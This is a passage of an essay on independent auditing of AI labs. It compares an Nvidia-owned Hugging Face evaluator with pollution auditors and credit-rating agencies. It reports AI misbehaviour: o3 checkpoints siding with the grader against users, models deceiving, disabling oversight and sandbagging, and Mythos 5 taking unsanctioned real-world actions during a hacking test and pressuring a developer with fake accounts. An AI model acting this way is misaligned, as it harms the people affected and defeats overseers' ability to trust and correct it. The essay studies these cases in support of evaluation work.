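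A late checkpoint from one of o3's training runs broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed would earn a reward. The pattern was similar on harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

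The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so the results do not establish how the released o3 behaves. The results also come from a single run and mostly concern coding. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for each model on a set of short programming tasks.

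A customer of OpenAI could not have done this study. Comparing stages of training required checkpoints that only OpenAI had, and changing the model's beliefs required fine-tuning those checkpoints. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt instead works badly, because the model may disbelieve it or treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

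Part of the study needed no such permission, though, because it used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. The researchers trained a version of this model to cheat on tests for a higher score, and its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat that experiment or try it on another open model.

### What outsiders have found

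Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, without any access to their reasoning, their instructions or the model. This suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal without inside access, but Hugging Face did so by being attacked, which no evaluation programme would want to rely on. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't emerge in controlled tests. These outsiders use models for a much wider range of purposes than any test suite covers.

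Deliberate tests have also found problems. Apollo Research found that several models available in 2024, including OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, could deceive people in pursuit of a goal their developers did not intend. Some models disabled oversight mechanisms or deliberately did badly on capability tests. An evaluator can look for this behavior by giving a model a task, tools and an opportunity to misbehave, and recording what it does. This requires no access to the weights, though seeing the model's raw reasoning would make its motive clearer.

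More recently, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and in 9 of the 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The outside body that found this had more than ordinary access, because the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

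The follow-up is more encouraging for outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and tried other models in it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated. An outside evaluator that finds a fault therefore shouldn't let a lab dismiss it on the grounds that the model knew it was a test.

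With open-weight models, outsiders can go much further. They can read the activations, fine-tune the model, suppress its awareness of being tested and rerun experiments as often as they like, all without permission. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, giving a personal view in May 2026, wrote that evaluators can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in a model, for instance with white-box techniques (Taylor). Goals that arise by accident during training may be harder to find.

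Publishing a model's weights does not by itself give outsiders full inside access to the developer, which would include earlier checkpoints, training data, internal logs and the chance to question staff. Outsiders also cannot assume that results from an open model hold for a closed one. If an outsider showed that a certain kind of training makes gpt-oss-120b dishonest, they would have good reason to ask whether OpenAI trains its closed models that way, but they would still need OpenAI to answer.

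### Claims an outside initiative could support

With only customer access, the Open Alignment Initiative could show that a named version of a model misbehaves in a particular setup and estimate how often it does so there. It could rerun a lab's test to check the published score, provided the lab has released enough detail, and could detect changes in a product after release. For open-weight models, it could also investigate why the model behaves as it does. None of this would require the contracts that embedded evaluators sign, so the lab would have no right to redact the findings.

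Without inside access, the initiative could not establish that a closed model is free of a particular fault, or that the model would behave as well if it did not treat the situation as a possible test. It could not reliably assess models the lab keeps for internal use. It also could not verify whether the lab monitors its agents properly, or trace a bad tendency to the training that caused it. A lab could volunteer documents on these points, but without the underlying records the initiative would mostly be reviewing the lab's own account.

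Rankings would need particular care, and Hugging Face might be tempted to publish them because of its experience with leaderboards. Suppose two models each deceive users in 2% of ordinary conversations. If one recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, it will score 1% and appear half as deceptive as the other. A customer who can't see the model's raw reasoning or activations can't reliably correct for this. More realistic tests would help, and UK AISI has built a tool for making them on top of Petri, an open-source evaluation tool that an outside initiative could also use.

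A careful report on a closed model would give the score, the number of trials, and an upper bound on the true rate of the behavior tested. "We found no deception in 3,000 trials" may be true, but readers will take it to mean that the model doesn't deceive. It would be better to add that the true rate in similar situations could be as high as 0.1%, or considerably higher if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

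## Whether an auditor's owner changes its findings

Even a careful report depends on what the auditors choose to test and how they grade it, and after the sale those auditors will work for Nvidia. It is too early to measure how that affects the Open Alignment Initiative's findings. But other industries have used private auditors for decades. Economists have measured how auditors behave when they depend on the companies they audit, and how a rating agency behaves when its owners hold shares in the companies it rates.

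### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

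Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and left 240 of them under the old system. At the other 233 they changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
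- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, whatever the auditor reported.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. These "backchecks" were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

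Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, plants hired their own auditors, who often reported false readings. Gujarat limits suspended particles in boiler fumes to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met this limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

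The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just under the particle limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator mostly reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to honest audits.

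The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but nobody had randomised the bonus. The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

These results are about who hires and pays an auditor, and don't directly address who owns one. If the initiative tests public products without asking the labs, it has no client to please, but its owner, Nvidia, does have clients. An honest report from the initiative could lose Nvidia a client, whereas an honest auditor in Gujarat risked losing its own. The pressure on Nvidia would reach the evaluators only through its management, which might weaken it.

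Pollution is also easier to audit than alignment. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, and the law sets a limit. An evaluator judging whether a model's answer was deceptive can more easily be lenient without fabricating results.

### Moody's and its largest shareholders

Credit ratings provide better evidence about ownership. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's became a publicly traded company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also held shares in companies that Moody's rated.

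*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) looked at bonds from companies that were important holdings of these two investors. Moody's rated those bonds more favourably than S&P and Fitch did. Borrowers pay all three agencies, so fees alone don't easily explain the difference.

General leniency at Moody's wouldn't explain these favourable ratings, because it wouldn't depend on who held a borrower's shares. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, did find that after Moody's went public, it rated borrowers more favourably than S&P did. But in the working paper that preceded the ownership study, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), they report that the favour grew with the size of the shareholding and with how long the investor had held it. They also found that Moody's ratings weren't more informative, which rules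 out the explanation that it knew these companies better.

*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, reached a similar result by another method. It estimated how Berkshire-affiliated companies' ratings would have moved if Moody's had never gone public, and found the actual ratings were persistently higher.

The bias also delayed downgrades. Moody's took an average of 71 days longer than S&P to lower its ratings of the related bonds, according to the Financial Times. Moody's told the newspaper that ownership of its shares "has absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it kept its analysts separate from its commercial side.

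Moody's sometimes published bad news about an owner. In April 2009 it cut the rating of Berkshire Hathaway, then its largest shareholder, from the top rating of Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). This is a counterexample, but Berkshire was already on credit watch elsewhere, so Moody's would have stood out more by leaving the rating alone. The episode suggests that an owner's influence is weakest when others have already published the bad news.

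Moody's is a closer comparison for a Hugging Face owned by Nvidia than the Gujarat auditors are, because Nvidia holds shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect could be larger at Hugging Face, because Nvidia will own all of it, while Berkshire and Davis owned less than a quarter of Moody's. It could also be less consistent, because Nvidia's interests in open models and in its own models sometimes favour a harsh finding. In neither case did an owner sell essential equipment to the companies under review, so the effect of Nvidia's chip sales remains a matter of judgement.

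The comparison of ratings can't show how the bias arose. Someone may have asked for favorable ratings, but analysts who know who owns their company may also be lenient without being asked. If so, Nvidia could keep a promise not to interfere and the findings might still favor it.

It would also be hard to detect a similar bias in the initiative's work. An early version of the Moody's study covered about 900 bonds, all of which S&P also rated, but there are only about five frontier labs. To run a similar test, researchers would need a second evaluator to examine the same models on many of the same tasks, and would need to know how much of each lab Nvidia owns.

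### What would protect the initiative's findings

In Gujarat, the plant's money couldn't influence the auditor because none of it reached the auditor. The equivalent for the initiative would be funding that Nvidia can't cut after a bad report, such as a fixed multi-year budget from foundations or governments. If the initiative is just a team inside Hugging Face, Nvidia will pay for it after the sale.

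Random assignment stopped plants from choosing a lenient auditor. Labs can't choose who tests their public products uninvited, so on this point the initiative may start in a better position than auditors the labs hire. But unlike the randomly assigned auditors, it can choose its own subjects. If it published a list of models and alignment tests and let a public lottery decide which to run each quarter, neither Hugging Face nor Nvidia could avoid an awkward pairing of model and test.

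Back-checks would suit the initiative especially well, because an open evaluation already publishes what a second team needs. Nvidia shouldn't fund that team, though. The team wouldn't need to check everything. If it independently redoes a random fifth of the results, an evaluator who has skewed ten of them has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or roughly 89%, chance of having at least one rechecked. Duflo and colleagues warn that checks alone would have been a weak incentive in Gujarat, since auditors could still have won business by being known as lenient. The initiative would have less of this problem if it had no clients.

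Fixed terms are easy to adopt. The Gujarat auditors knew their fee before they took a reading, and they filed their findings in a standard format. The initiative has no such terms on record, but if it announced its tests in advance, it could fix its grader and token budgets at the same time.

The evidence for publication rights is mixed. Auditors in both groups in Gujarat sent their reports to the regulator, and under the old system many were false. Moody's published its ratings and they were still biased, so being free to publish doesn't make an auditor honest. But outsiders discovered the bias only because they could compare Moody's published ratings with those of its competitors. Readers of the initiative's reports therefore need someone else's results to compare them with, and the initiative needs a guarantee that Nvidia can't block or delay a report. It is unclear whether any such guarantee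 exists.

The Moody's results also support recusal, where an evaluator stays out of cases in which it has an interest. Transluce's policy applies this rule to individuals with a significant financial interest in a developer. If Hugging Face applied the same rule to its parent company's stakes, it would have to stop evaluating OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving the initiative with little to do. It would be more practical to print Nvidia's stake in each lab next to that lab's results and have another organisation repeat the tests where the stake is large.

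Of these measures, having outsiders recheck the audits seems the most achievable. This requires no concession from Nvidia as long as Hugging Face publishes its code and transcripts, but it can't detect bias in which tests Hugging Face chose to run.

### The White House Accord

The frontier labs will soon need auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump called it morally binding.

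The companies agreed to four layers of control, described in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team makes sure that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

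The accord set no dates, but the White House set some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies, which it listed as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, each must form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

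Oddly, an auditor that starts in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January, and those standards will be the company's own.

The accord also doesn't specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. Each company will pick and pay its own auditor, as the plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The plants' reports at least went to a regulator, but under the accord they go to the company's own board.

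So nothing in the accord would clearly stop OpenAI or Anthropic from hiring Hugging Face, even under Nvidia's ownership. If a lab hired Hugging Face this month, its auditor would be owned by Hugging Face's founders and investors and, if the sale closes on schedule, by the lab's chip supplier by the middle of 2027. Nvidia also has to hire an external auditor, and Hugging Face could hardly count as one once Nvidia owns it.

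A bigger obstacle is that checking a lab's monitoring requires inside access. The initiative's tests of public models might help a lab's auditor, but they wouldn't satisfy the accord by themselves.

### Illinois and the other states

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits of large frontier developers start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires annual independent audits.

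In Illinois too, the developer hires the auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers must "retain an independent third party to audit their compliance annually". The law also covers the auditors' access and reporting (BillTrack50, *IL SB0315*). Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

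Which labs Hugging Face can audit will depend heavily on how broadly "independent" is defined. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". A test of independence that relied only on this definition would treat Hugging Face as part of Nvidia after the sale and bar it from auditing Nvidia. It would probably still let Hugging Face audit OpenAI, because Nvidia is a supplier and minority shareholder of OpenAI, which doesn't normally amount to control. The test would therefore not cover the conflict of interest that worries the initiative's critics.

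The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators come closer to covering this case, because they exclude organisations that do other significant business with frontier labs. To keep a chip maker's subsidiary from auditing the chip maker's customers, a state would need a similar rule that applied to both the auditor and its owner.

An Illinois auditor will also need a lab's documents about its internal models. If the initiative wants to do that work, it has until 2028 to become a different kind of organisation, with contracts, confidentiality rules and staff who know how to audit a company's procedures.

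### Who would set the standard

Others may not be ready either. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. That is a little harsh, since METR, Apollo Research and others already do parts of the job, but none of them audits labs every year against a common standard.

Desai would build the profession on existing practice in accounting and cybersecurity. Auditors would need minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before starting, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. Their reports would list what the audit had not covered, so that customers didn't mistake a narrow assessment for approval of the whole system. She would closely scrutinize any firm that had helped design the controls it was auditing. Under that principle,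 Nvidia's offer to help Hugging Face with model evaluation deserves attention in any evaluation of Nvidia's own models.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, already have a combined scheme on sale. It pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Quarterly testing makes sense because these products change so often. Desai concedes that better methods don't guarantee credible results. The Gujarat auditors, for example, had relevant degrees, official certificates and a standard form, and many still reported what their clients wanted.

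Disclosure and qualifications therefore look too weak on their own. Gujarat's results support having someone other than the lab choose the auditor, which a government could do without employing the auditors itself. It could collect a fee from each lab, assign auditors from an approved list and pay others to repeat part of their work.

The government could also do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would evaluate models before release and new private assessors would do further work. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier labs, using government assessors could be faster than building a private industry from scratch and could make the assessments more independent. But the assessments would depend on the agency's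 capacity. Under the proposed framework, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

The Open Alignment Initiative might fit such a system better as a checker than as an auditor. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat repeated measurements and showed where the auditors had been wrong, but never audited the plants themselves. Hugging Face could do the same for the parts of a lab's audit that concern public models, by rerunning the tests and publishing the results. Nvidia's ownership would still be a reason for caution, but readers could compare Hugging Face's results with the auditor's, and a disagreement would give someone else a reason to run the test again.
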